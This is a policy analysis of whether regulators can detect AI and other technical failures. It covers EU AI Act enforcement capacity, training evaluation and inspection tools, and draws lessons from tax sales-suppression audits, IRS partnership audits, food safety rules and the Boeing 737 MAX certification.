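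EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, 21 of the 27 had not submitted a national law to implement the Act, and 13 had not announced which authorities they would use. Marcelin (2026) noted in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that the European Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries by March 2026. The Commission marked three of them, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

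The Future of Life Institute's tracker was more encouraging by 17 June 2026. It covers market surveillance authorities and also notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that assess products before sale.

| Status in June 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly settled | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
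| Neither kind named | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Sources disagree even on these basic facts. The tracker lists a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that names three market surveillance authorities. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report of 6 August, said Denmark had still not appointed its national supervisor. The law may cover only some of the Act's rules. CMS wrote that every country had met its duty to notify the Commission, apparently because it counted the existing lists of product inspectorates.

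A citizen with a complaint needs to know which of these accounts is right. The Commission calls complaints essential to enforcing the Act, but they can be misrouted when the right office is hard to find, as calls about hiring tools were in New York. The Commission can start legal proceedings against countries that have missed the deadline.

### The dates now in force

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, assess people for essential services or help run critical infrastructure. The timetable is now as follows.

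| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent; labeling duties for older AI image and text generators |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
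| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules for hiring tools have therefore been delayed by 16 months. Two of the stated reasons are that countries were late in setting up their authorities and that the technical standards weren't ready.

The delay gives inspectors time to learn, but it also leaves them with fewer cases to practice on. Until December 2027, the Act doesn't require makers of hiring tools to meet the high-risk rules on documentation, testing or human oversight. An official who finds a biased tool before then will have to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination law.

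Many tools will remain exempt after that date, because the rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. An inspector who finds a fault in 2028 in a hiring tool sold in 2026 will first have to establish what the vendor has changed, and may need version records that the vendor never had to keep.

The amendments also shift some inspection work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the office gains responsibility for certain systems built by the makers of those models, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. This should spare national inspectors some of the hardest technical cases, but they will still handle the many products in which one company's model runs inside another company's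 software.

### Staff numbers against the original estimate

When it proposed the Act, the European Commission estimated that supervision might take between one and 25 full-time staff per country, depending on what the country already had. The estimate comes from its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021). If every country needed the maximum, the total would be

27 × 25 = 675

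The estimate works out to about a third of a person for each of CMS's 2,000 authorities, or about 16 people for each of the 41 that Cabas Arráiz found, which seems much closer to a working inspectorate. It makes sense if each country has one strong central team, but not if every product inspectorate is supposed to have its own in-depth understanding of AI.

*Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, puts the planned staff of the agency (AESIA) at 55, more than twice the top of the range. In July 2026, AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia* (2026) named the successful candidates for 19 permanent posts, filled by competition. Some or all of the 19 may be part of the 55. The figures don't show how many of these people will examine AI systems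 and how many will write guidance, answer inquiries or run the office.

A new agency needs more people than an existing inspectorate that takes on an extra task, so Spain's example doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Other countries could meet the estimate on paper by adding the task to a few telecoms inspectors' job descriptions.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the European Commission's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff. Hiring more is difficult. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that the most sought-after people often leave for higher pay in the United States. National authorities recruit from the same pool and usually offer lower salaries.

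The European Data Protection Supervisor, which will inspect the EU's own institutions, built its AI unit partly by moving officers from other departments, according to its head (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). Transfers quickly bring in people who know how to run an investigation, but each one leaves a gap in another department that won't show up in a headcount of the new unit.

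Better figures should exist, because Article 70 required every country to report by August 2025, and every two years after that, on its authorities' staff and money and whether these were adequate. The European Commission asked governments for these reports in a single sentence of a June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the same letter, it asked notifying authorities how they would find enough staff with expertise in AI and law, but its detailed questions about market surveillance authorities concerned their legal powers and how they would divide the work.

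The Commission must pass the reports to a board of national representatives but has no duty under Article 70 to publish them. Each government also assesses its own budget in these reports, and one that reports inadequate resources admits that it is failing a legal obligation.

### Asking regulators whether they are ready

Researchers began asking regulators about AI before the Act existed. Aitken, Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, drew on interviews with staff at British regulators for *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022). They found gaps in knowledge, skills and resources, and some regulators were much further along in their preparations than others. The study came out a few months before ChatGPT, so its findings are now dated.

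In *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reported on interviews with 70 people from data protection authorities in all 27 member states. The interviewees described shortages of staff and of technical specialists, including for work on AI. This is useful evidence about the AI Act because several countries have given these authorities a role in enforcing it. However, the interviews average fewer than three people per country, so one person's frustration can easily be taken as a finding about the whole country.

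The interviews help identify problems that recur in different places. Neither study can be used to estimate what share of regulators could recognize a faulty AI system, since neither was a survey with a response rate.

More recent evidence consists mainly of individual opinions. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025), Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft parts of the Act, says that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing technical staff to technology companies. He thinks authorities need real experts simply to understand what companies tell them. He expects building the capacity to regulate to take at least two to three years. Counting from May 2025, that means 2027 or 2028 at the earliest, roughly when the high-risk rules begin to apply.

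These people are well placed to know about vacancies, budgets and resignations, but they have little way of knowing what their inspectors miss, because inspectors can't report failures they don't notice.

Two hypothetical authorities each oversee firms with a total of 40 AI failures. Inspectors at the first notice 20, can't keep up with the follow-up work and tell a researcher that they are overwhelmed. Inspectors at the second notice two, deal with both promptly and say that they are coping well. A survey would rank the second authority higher, even though it missed 38 failures and the first missed 20. New York's consumer agency, which told state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, may have been in the second authority's position.

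Incentives can bias the answers in either direction. An authority that wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress its shortages, while a minister who must certify that resources are adequate has a reason to play them down. A good course might also lower an authority's self-rating by showing staff how much they had been overlooking.

Asking the organizations under inspection has the same weakness. Before the AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor asked the EU's institutions to check for prohibited AI, stop any they found and report back. None reported any. That may well be accurate, since EU bodies seem unlikely to run many of the systems that the Act bans, but an institution that failed to recognize a banned system would also have reported none.

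### Courses and how to grade them

Some training is now available to regulators. UNESCO has worked with the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure on case studies and training for the authorities that will supervise AI in Europe. The European Data Protection Supervisor relies more on learning through contact with other EU bodies. It has set up a network of AI experts across the EU's institutions and made study visits to Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

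A visit can teach an inspector a lot that no lecture will about how border guards use a system. But the Supervisor will later inspect Europol and Frontex, among other bodies. The Supervisor's staff learn what a normal system looks like from the people who run it, and may come to regard that system's faults as normal too.

The Supervisor has also started a pilot "sandbox", in which institutions can try out AI with a regulator's guidance. Wiewiórowski describes it partly as a test of whether his own staff have the technical skill to run one properly. Few agencies test their own ability in practice, and a published result would be more useful than another survey.

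Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor who studied workplace training, proposed in 1959 that employers judge a course at four levels. The table applies these levels to a course on AI scribes.

| Level | What an agency would measure | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether inspectors found the course useful | Feedback forms, which agencies can collect easily |
| Learning | Whether they find more errors in test notes, including kinds the course left out | Laboratory volunteers caught more AI errors after reading where the system tended to fail |
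| Changed behavior | Whether they ask for recordings and compare them with the notes on real visits | Food inspectors recorded 17 to 19% more violations after a program of peer review and training |
| Results | Whether they miss fewer faults, and patients come to less harm | None for a course on AI |

No published study appears to have measured what regulators miss in real inspections after taking an AI course. The food inspectors' results suggest that inspectors can change how they work, but the laboratory experiments on practice with known targets give little reason to expect a course on known AI failures to help inspectors recognize new ones.

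The levels are easy to confuse. If 95% of participants say that a course prepared them to inspect AI, that measures satisfaction, though it sounds like a measure of behavior. A multiple-choice exam measures learning, but only of what it covers. Asking participants six months later whether they inspect differently produces another self-report. The agency would do better to pull 20 of the participants' recent files and count how many contain a comparison the inspector made independently of the vendor.

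Citation counts aren't enough for the top level because, as with FDA's courses, a fall could be as good a sign as a rise. An agency also needs an independent way to know which faults were present, such as planting them itself or having a specialist check later.

A large agency already has enough inspectors to run a fair trial. Suppose untrained inspectors catch 30% of planted faults and the agency hopes a course will raise this to 50%. By the formula used for the hiring tool, it would need to plant about 93 faults in each group's files, or three for each of 31 inspectors. In practice it would need somewhat more, since a careful inspector tends to catch all three. If the agency can't train everyone at once, it can draw lots for the first places and use those still waiting as the comparison group.

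Inspectors will face the same problem when they judge training at companies. The Act originally required firms to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendments, firms only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. A company can show an inspector that 400 employees completed an online course, but an attendance list doesn't record even how trainees reacted to the course, which is the first level of Kirkpatrick's model for evaluating training.

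### Tools that might supply missing expertise

An authority that can't hire an expert might be able to give its inspectors software with some of an expert's knowledge. An AI assistant could suggest asking for a hiring tool's complete decision data, write a program to calculate the impact ratios and point out that the vendor's test report covers an older version. This would help inspectors recognize failures more directly than a course would, because they wouldn't need to remember a lesson from two years ago.

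Regulators have announced more staff, courses and tools than they have evaluated. In May 2026 the head of Spain's data protection agency, Lorenzo Cotino, argued that supervision will have to be automated, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026). His agency has also approved a policy on its own use of AI. These show what the agency intends, and it may turn out to be right, but they are not evidence that software has helped its staff catch a violation.

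Financial regulators started earlier. By 2023, supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) were using a tool called Athena to search and sort documents about banks, and another called Heimdall to read the questionnaires that banks submit about proposed directors. These tools may save supervisors a lot of reading, but to show that Heimdall also improves detection, the ECB would have to count the unsuitable directors whom supervisors caught with it and would otherwise have approved.

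The Wisconsin trial of a model used to find manure in satellite images is better evidence, because specialists checked the model's findings. The tool did bring real cases to an official's attention, but the rules covered fewer than a fifth of them.

But whether a photograph shows manure has a clear answer. A tool that reads AI-written medical notes needs the recording to determine whether "no history of seizures" is what the patient said.

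Where the records exist, the possible gain is large. Take 10,000 notes from a scribe that fails once in 1,000 cases, so that ten are wrong. Suppose a tool compares every note with its recording, catches seven of the ten errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound notes. It will flag about 107 notes. An inspector who reads those will see seven real failures, whereas one who reads 107 notes at random will on average see

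107 × 0.001 ≈ 0.1

The Act gives market surveillance authorities the power to monitor systems remotely, so in principle an authority could run such a check every week instead of once per visit. That would help catch faults that one update introduces and the next removes.

The inspector would still not know about the three errors the tool missed. They are among the 9,893 notes it passed, and an inspector who checked 500 of those at random would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one. Planting notes with known errors would give a quicker estimate of how often the tool misses errors, but only for the kinds of error planted.

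The tool may also miss some errors systematically. If the inspector's tool and the clinic's scribe run on the same underlying model, both may transcribe the same drug name wrongly, and the tool will then confirm the error. Before buying a tool, an agency should ask which model it uses and test it on errors from several different scribes. The agency should also keep some inspectors working without the tool for a while, for comparison. Otherwise it may never learn whether the tool helps inspectors catch more failures or just leads them to agree with the software more quickly.

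## Specialist units in tax and food enforcement

An agency that can't put an expert in every local office can gather a few in a specialist unit, as tax and food regulators have done for decades. Their experience suggests that a unit's results depend at least as much on which cases it gets as on how good its experts are.

### How specialists get their cases

Many cases reach a specialist unit by referral, which is a general inspector's decision to pass a case on. Suppose general inspectors visit firms that have 100 faulty AI systems between them. They refer 20 of the faulty systems, and the specialists recognize 90% of those:

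100 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 18

If the specialists were perfect, they would catch all 20 faulty systems that the inspectors refer. If the inspectors referred 40 faulty systems, the same imperfect specialists would catch 36. Specialists catch nothing when nobody consults them, as with the technology office that New York's consumer agency could have asked about hiring tools.

Doubling referrals is harder than it sounds, because inspectors also refer systems that work properly. Say the 100 faulty systems are among 1,000, and inspectors refer 5% of the 900 sound ones, or 45. The unit then receives 65 cases. If the agency tells inspectors to refer anything odd, they might refer 40 faulty systems but also 15% of the sound ones, or 135, for a total of 175 cases. If the unit still has time for only 65 and can't tell in advance which ones matter, it will catch

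65 × (40 / 175) × 0.90 ≈ 13

which is fewer than before. An agency that asks for more referrals also needs more specialists, or a quick way to sort the cases that arrive.

Specialists can also select cases themselves from data or tips, which lets them reach firms that no inspector suspected. They can also join general inspectors on ordinary visits. If a specialist joined 65 visits chosen at random, only six or seven of the systems would be faulty, and the specialist would recognize about six. That is a third as many as from 65 referrals, but the inspectors would have failed to refer about five of the six. An agency can therefore use joint visits to learn how many faulty systems its inspectors fail to refer, which it can't learn from referrals.

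### Software that deletes sales from tills

Restaurants and shops have always been able to hide cash sales by not ringing them up. In the 1990s, tax officials began to discover software that let owners ring up every sale and delete some after closing. The OECD's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013) describes two kinds. Phantomware is built into the till's own program, and the owner opens it with an invisible button or a combination of keys. A zapper is a separate program, often on a USB stick, that the owner removes after use.

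Either kind can delete a chosen amount of the day's takings or replace expensive dishes with cheap ones. Some versions also adjust the stock records and renumber the remaining receipts.

Ordinary auditors missed this because they largely checked whether a business's records agreed with one another, and the software kept those records consistent. Comparisons with other businesses could fail too. One restaurant reported a cash ratio that looked normal by national statistics, but investigators later found the true figure was much higher. If many restaurants are cheating, the national statistics will partly reflect false records.

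Several countries responded by training computer audit specialists, or e-auditors. They copied thousands of transactions from the till into analysis software and looked for unusual patterns. They also learned to decrypt passwords, expose hidden manager functions and question staff about using the till. In criminal cases, forensic investigators copied the entire hard drive. One method was to compare the sales file's current size with any earlier size recorded in the antivirus program's log. A difference could mean that somebody had altered the file.

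E-auditors usually depended on a general auditor to call them in. The OECD advises general auditors to walk around the premises, note the make of the till, and ask about any old tills supposedly no longer in use. General auditors needed to know that the software existed, but they didn't need to find it themselves. For AI, this suggests that a short course on when to call a specialist could be more useful than a long one on how models work.

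General auditors could also use evidence that the software didn't control. A restaurant might delete half its pizza sales from the till, but its suppliers would still have invoices for the flour. Slovenian inspectors visited shops at the end of the trading day and found that the tills showed three times the sales recorded on other days.

In the United Kingdom, auditors took a three-day course on reprogramming tills to reveal suppressed sales. In one local project, 68% of the audits that followed led to tax assessments. The result is encouraging for a short course, but the project had no comparison group and may have picked businesses that already looked suspicious.

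Specialists could sometimes act without a referral. When tax authorities investigated a supplier of the software, they could obtain its customer list and audit the customers.

Suppliers also learned from the specialists. In cases from Sweden and Norway, an early version of one program left many traces, including files containing the original sales. The manufacturer learned what tax officials had found, and later versions removed most of the traces and changed the dates on files. The OECD keeps its detailed list of traces confidential, presumably for this reason. A specialist unit for AI would also have to keep updating its methods, because vendors can learn which tests it runs.

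The published results are hard to interpret. Sweden's roughly 2,000 audits of cash businesses from 2006 to 2010 found about €150 million in unpaid tax, or €75,000 per audit. In its summary, the OECD says Sweden "recovered" this money, but a business that owes tax may never pay it. The audits also found that businesses had hidden 20 to 40% of their turnover, but that range would apply to Swedish cash businesses in general only if those audited were representative.

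### Recorders that owners can't alter

Some governments have since made the fraud easier to detect without an expert by requiring tills to have a device that securely stores each sale as it happens. Some of these devices also send the data to the tax authority. The OECD's *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud* (2017) reports that in Quebec the time needed to audit a restaurant fell from 70 hours to three, and that annual inspections rose from 120 to 8,000.

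The recorders can't account for all of that increase. The 120 old audits would have taken

120 × 70 = 8,400 hours

which is enough for 2,800 of the new ones. To carry out 8,000, Quebec would have needed 24,000 hours, nearly three times as many as before. A three-hour check may also cover less than a 70-hour audit did.

Value-added tax revenue rose by 15% in the affected sectors in Hungary's first year with the recorders. In Rwanda, revenue from value-added tax on sales rose by 20% in about two years. The tax authorities supplied many of these figures, and inflation or economic growth could explain part of the increases. Still, the recorders very likely had some effect, since businesses can no longer edit the day's sales in private.

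AI regulators could require something similar, such as a log that records each decision and the model version behind it, and that neither the vendor nor the user can alter. But the log wouldn't show whether the decisions were right, just as a till recorder doesn't capture a sale that nobody rings up.

### Audits of large partnerships

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has struggled with large partnerships, which are closer to AI in complexity. A partnership generally pays no income tax itself but passes its profits and losses to its partners, some of which may be partnerships with partners of their own. The number of large partnerships with at least 20 such layers rose from 36 in 2002 to more than 6,000 by 2019, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Enforcement* (2023). In some structures, income loops back to the partnership it came from.

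In focus groups in 2014, IRS auditors told GAO that they had limited knowledge of partnership tax law and might work on a partnership audit only once every few years. They depended on specialists and lawyers, and waiting for answers could use up weeks or months of the roughly 18 months available for an audit. The lawyers thought few of their answers were late, but they had not tracked how many requests came from audits of large partnerships. The training budget of the division that audited large partnerships had fallen by 92% in four years.

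From 2010 to 2018, almost 81% of IRS audits of large partnerships led to no change to the tax return, more than double the rate for large corporations. When auditors made changes, they lowered the partnership's income by an average of $264,000. For tax year 2019, the IRS audited 54 of 20,052 large partnerships.

A high no-change rate could mean that most of these partnerships obeyed the law or that auditors couldn't find the violations, and GAO could not tell which. If auditors change 19% of returns, either of these could be true:

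20% have errors × 95% detected = 19%

95% have errors × 20% detected = 19%

When IRS audits find nothing wrong, the IRS needs to choose its audits better if the taxpayers had complied, and it needs better auditors if they missed something. An AI inspectorate that finds nothing wrong at four firms out of five will also have to determine whether the firms had no problems or its inspectors missed them.

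The IRS uses statistical models to help select returns, and experts supplied many of the models' assumptions about risk. To test the models, the IRS had experts examine returns the models had rated as risky, but not a representative sample of the rest. GAO warned that this could leave the IRS unaware of problems its experts didn't already know about. One of the models also looks for returns that stand out from the others. But the research paper that IRS officials cited in support suggests that partnerships copy one another's tax avoidance, in which case the offenders' returns may not stand out.

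*The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that some IRS examiners had consulted specialists late or not at all. In a program for the largest partnerships, the IRS therefore began having specialists review each selected return and point out risky areas before an examiner receives it, so examiners get expert advice without first having to notice a problem.

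The early results are poor. The program selected 82 returns, and by the end of 2025 it had closed 36 cases, 33 of them with no change. The final no-change rate could be much lower, because examinations that find nothing may finish sooner. At best, if all 43 examinations still in progress led to a change, the rate would be 33 out of 79, or 42%, a great improvement on 81%.

The IRS also failed to follow up on problems it had already noticed. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained unexplained discrepancies. A discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone owes tax, but 163 partnerships didn't answer and the IRS rejected the answers of another 182. Agents with expertise in different areas of tax reviewed the replies in two successive rounds while the legal deadline for examining the returns approached. In April 2024 the IRS decided to use its staff elsewhere, and it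 examined none of the partnerships over their responses.

### Money recovered and money added

TIGTA also cites a study, in which the IRS took part, that found examining complex partnerships returned $20 for every dollar spent. This is hard to reconcile with an average adjustment of minus $264,000. The two figures may cover different partnerships and years, and a change in a partnership's income doesn't translate directly into tax. A few very large cases could also produce a high average return even if most examinations recovered nothing.

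Even an accurate figure for revenue per dollar may be a poor measure of the specialists' skill, because they often get the cases with the most money at stake. Suppose general auditors refer their most promising cases, and the specialists recover $50 million. If the general auditors could have recovered $40 million from the same cases, the specialists added only $10 million. When the agency has more suitable cases than its specialists can handle, it could measure this difference by randomly assigning cases to specialists or general auditors and comparing the results.

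The same caution applies to Tax Inspectors Without Borders, which the OECD and the United Nations Development Programme launched in 2015. It sends experienced auditors, some of them retired, to work beside tax officials in developing countries. They typically help with audits of multinational companies, where officials may need to judge whether a subsidiary paid its parent a fair price for using a brand name or for a loan. Local officials remain in charge of the audit and learn by working on a real case.

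The sponsors credit the program with well over a billion dollars in extra tax. Some of that money would probably have come in anyway, since countries have good reason to ask for help with their largest cases. Authorities may also assess far more tax than they eventually collect. A better test of the teaching would be whether local auditors, after the expert leaves, find similar problems at companies the expert never looked at.

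An AI expert who sits beside an inspector can spot a problem in a file that the inspector would never have referred, and can explain it while both are looking at the evidence. But this arrangement is slow, because an expert who spends a month on one company can't advise on 50 others.

### A specialist unit after the cuts

The IRS hired heavily in 2023 and 2024 with money from the Inflation Reduction Act, then lost much of its workforce in 2025. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* gives the staff numbers below, and Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) gives the number of partnership examinations.

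| Fiscal year | Examination and collection staff at year's end | Partnership examinations started |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,098 | 6,709 |
| 2024 | 27,217 | 2,285 |
| 2025 | 19,612 | 1,589 |

About 86% of the fall in partnership examinations came in 2024, when staff numbers rose by more than a third, so the cuts of 2025 can't explain most of it. The inspector general attributes the decline to a reorganization, staff transfers and training delays, followed by the cuts. The IRS had announced its new unit for partnerships and similar businesses in September 2023, so the reorganization may have disrupted the work it was meant to increase. An agency that sets up an AI unit should probably expect fewer inspections at first.

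The new unit then shrank before its work could produce results. It had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than 200 of them by the end of the year, nearly half of them revenue agents, who carry out audits. The division that contains the unit lost 28% of its staff, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. GlobeSt (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the IRS had hired and trained hundreds of examiners for partnership audits, but that senior leaders had since left and the audits had slowed dramatically.

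Examination and collection staff across the IRS had fallen to 17,517 by 10 January 2026. The agency has begun to refill some posts. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* counts about 2,000 new employees by January, compared with 31,273 departures.

Revenue from audits fell by 35% in fiscal year 2025, to $6.5 billion. The drop probably reflects only part of the damage, because audits take years and many that produced this revenue began before the cuts. An AI unit that lost its best people might likewise report respectable results for a year or two while it finished old cases.

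### From looking and smelling to checking the plan

Food regulators faced an invisible hazard long before tax authorities did. For most of the 20th century, American meat inspectors checked carcasses for disease by sight, touch and smell. They couldn't detect *E. coli* O157:H7 this way. In 1993, the bacterium killed four children in an outbreak linked to undercooked hamburgers at the Jack in the Box restaurant chain.

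In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture adopted a rule that requires meat and poultry plants to use a system called hazard analysis and critical control points. Each plant lists what could make its food dangerous and identifies the steps where it can control those hazards. It sets a limit for each step, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keeps records that show whether it met the limit. Inspectors check the plan and the records, and watch whether workers follow the plan. The FDA adopted similar rules for seafood and juice, and a 2011 law extended the approach to most other food the agency regulates.

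The records let an inspector who arrives on Tuesday see that an oven was too cool the previous Thursday. This helps inspectors catch failures that come and go, which a single visit would usually miss. Inspectors can also challenge the plan itself. If a peanut roaster leaves salmonella out of its plan, the omission can be a violation even if nobody has fallen ill. A law that required AI users to list foreseeable failures would similarly let inspectors cite them for a careless list, though the inspectors would have to know enough to notice what was missing.

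Records are less useful if the company can hide or invent them. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America sickened more than 700 people and may have contributed to nine deaths. State inspectors had visited its plant in Blakely, Georgia, and found mostly minor problems. During the outbreak, the FDA obtained the plant's laboratory results, which showed it had repeatedly found salmonella. The company had also sent customers false laboratory certificates. An inspector could have learned more from the laboratory that ran the tests than from another tour of the plant.

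After meat and poultry plants adopted the system, the Department of Agriculture reported finding salmonella in a smaller share of its samples. But the 1996 rule also set limits on salmonella and required slaughterhouses to test for *E. coli*, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from inspecting plans and records.

### Canned food and FDA's specialized investigators

Some plans are hard to judge without special training. Canned beans or soup can contain spores of the bacterium that causes botulism, and the manufacturer has to heat the center of the can enough to kill them. Food scientists convert the time at any temperature into the equivalent time at 121°C:

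equivalent minutes = actual minutes × 10^((temperature − 121) / 10)

Three minutes at 121°C count as three. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high and the true temperature is 119°C, they count as only

3 × 10^(−0.2) ≈ 1.9

At 121°C, each 0.21 minutes of heating kills about 90% of the remaining spores, so the missing 1.1 minutes would leave nearly 200,000 times as many alive. An inspector without this training might see a spotless plant with a complete temperature log and think an error of two degrees hardly mattered.

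FDA has had special rules for these foods since the 1970s. It expects investigators to complete a course on canned food before they inspect the plants that make it, and the plants' supervisors must attend an approved school. The product determines who should inspect the plant, so the agency doesn't have to wait for a general inspector to sense a problem. A health regulator could similarly send someone trained to test AI triage tools to every clinic that has one, but it would first need a reliable list of those clinics.

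Botulism from commercially canned food is now very rare in the United States. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much the investigators' course contributed, and the rules on equipment, the manufacturers' own training and the heating processes they must file with FDA probably account for much of the success.

FDA applied specialization much more widely in May 2017. Until then it had organized its field staff mainly by region, and an investigator might visit a food plant one week and a medical device maker the next. Since then, investigators have worked in programs for particular products, such as food, drugs or medical devices, under managers who specialize in the same field.

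There is good reason to expect specialization to help, because investigators who see the same kind of plant every week get more of the recent practice that was associated with more findings in the earlier study of drug inspections. But with fewer qualified people, the same investigator may also return to a plant more often, and inspections by returning investigators predicted recalls less well in the study of medical devices. Both studies used inspections from before the switch, so neither can show whether specialization worked.

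No published evaluation appears to have measured whether the specialized investigators miss less. Comparing violations before and after 2017 would be unreliable, because new food rules were taking effect at about the same time and the pandemic interrupted routine inspections in 2020. A better study could compare plants that gained a specialist with plants that already had one, since some investigators worked almost entirely on one product before the switch. If specialization helps, inspection results should have improved more as predictors of recalls at the plants that gained a specialist.

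## Specialist units in aviation and for AI

Aviation regulators have more specialists than most regulators, and the companies they oversee must submit far more technical detail than a cannery or a restaurant. Yet the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX before most of its specialists understood a piece of software that later contributed to two crashes. Those crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The agency had people who could have understood the software, but each had only part of the information.

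### Who checks an airliner

Four groups share aviation safety oversight in the United States. General inspectors visit factories, airlines and repair shops to see whether companies build and maintain aircraft as approved. Certification engineers judge new designs before airlines can fly them. Senior technical specialists advise the whole Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on subjects such as crash dynamics or software. The fourth group consists of selected employees of the manufacturers, who inspect aircraft and approve designs on the FAA's behalf under Organization Designation Authorization.

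The FAA has few such specialists. According to one FAA vacancy notice, the certification service has about 1,500 employees, 20 of them chief scientists. The FAA's *Senior Technical Experts Program (STEP)* lists one person under artificial intelligence and machine learning.

Boeing's authorized unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities conducted the review.

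Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and the review did not object to the practice. Company engineers know the aircraft best, and no government could easily hire 1,500 more engineers. But delegation works only if the regulator's few engineers learn which of the company's thousands of decisions deserve their attention.

### What Boeing told the FAA

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the plane's nose down in certain risky conditions. Boeing added it to make the MAX's handling meet safety rules. In both crashes, it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

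The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, compiled a timeline of the approval (DOT OIG, 2020). Boeing showed the FAA 482 slides at a technical meeting in May 2012, and two lines of text mentioned MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing presented MCAS as a minor change to an existing system that would work only at higher speeds.

In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer more than four times as far. Boeing did not point out the change to the FAA's certification engineers. Shortly afterwards, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and the official who approved the removal had not heard about the new version.

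Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so by then it would have moved

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. After nine seconds the figure would be 2.43 degrees. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

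Another assumption concerned how often a failure would matter. A failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous" had to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing's safety assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-1,000 probability that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flying range. The system itself then had to reach only one in 10,000:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

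The reviewers said this was not a standard way to show compliance. A specialist could have questioned both assumptions without examining any code, but only after seeing them. Boeing kept important assumptions in internal documents and sent the FAA a summary.

### Who understood the whole system

Some people at the FAA did know about the change. The reviews describe roughly the following division of knowledge.

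| Part of the FAA | Knowledge of the expanded MCAS |
|---|---|
| Flight-test staff | Knew that it worked over a wider range of speeds |
| Certification engineers | Had documents that did not make its inputs and limits clear |
| Officials who assessed pilot training | Did not know about the revisions |
| Human factors experts, who study how people use equipment | Were very few, and nobody had marked MCAS for their attention |

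The flight-test staff knew about the change, but that knowledge did not reach the officials who needed it to make decisions about training. In terms of the detection chain, an official had seen the change, but it was not that official's job to recognize what it meant for an airline pilot.

Boeing's paperwork made this worse. The MAX was a new version of an older plane, so many of the documents were revisions of earlier ones, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA also relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, so in effect Boeing decided which of its systems to refer to the specialists. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant.

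The FAA then lost another chance to examine MCAS by delegating more of the certification work to Boeing's unit. It first delegated about 40% of the project's certification plans and kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

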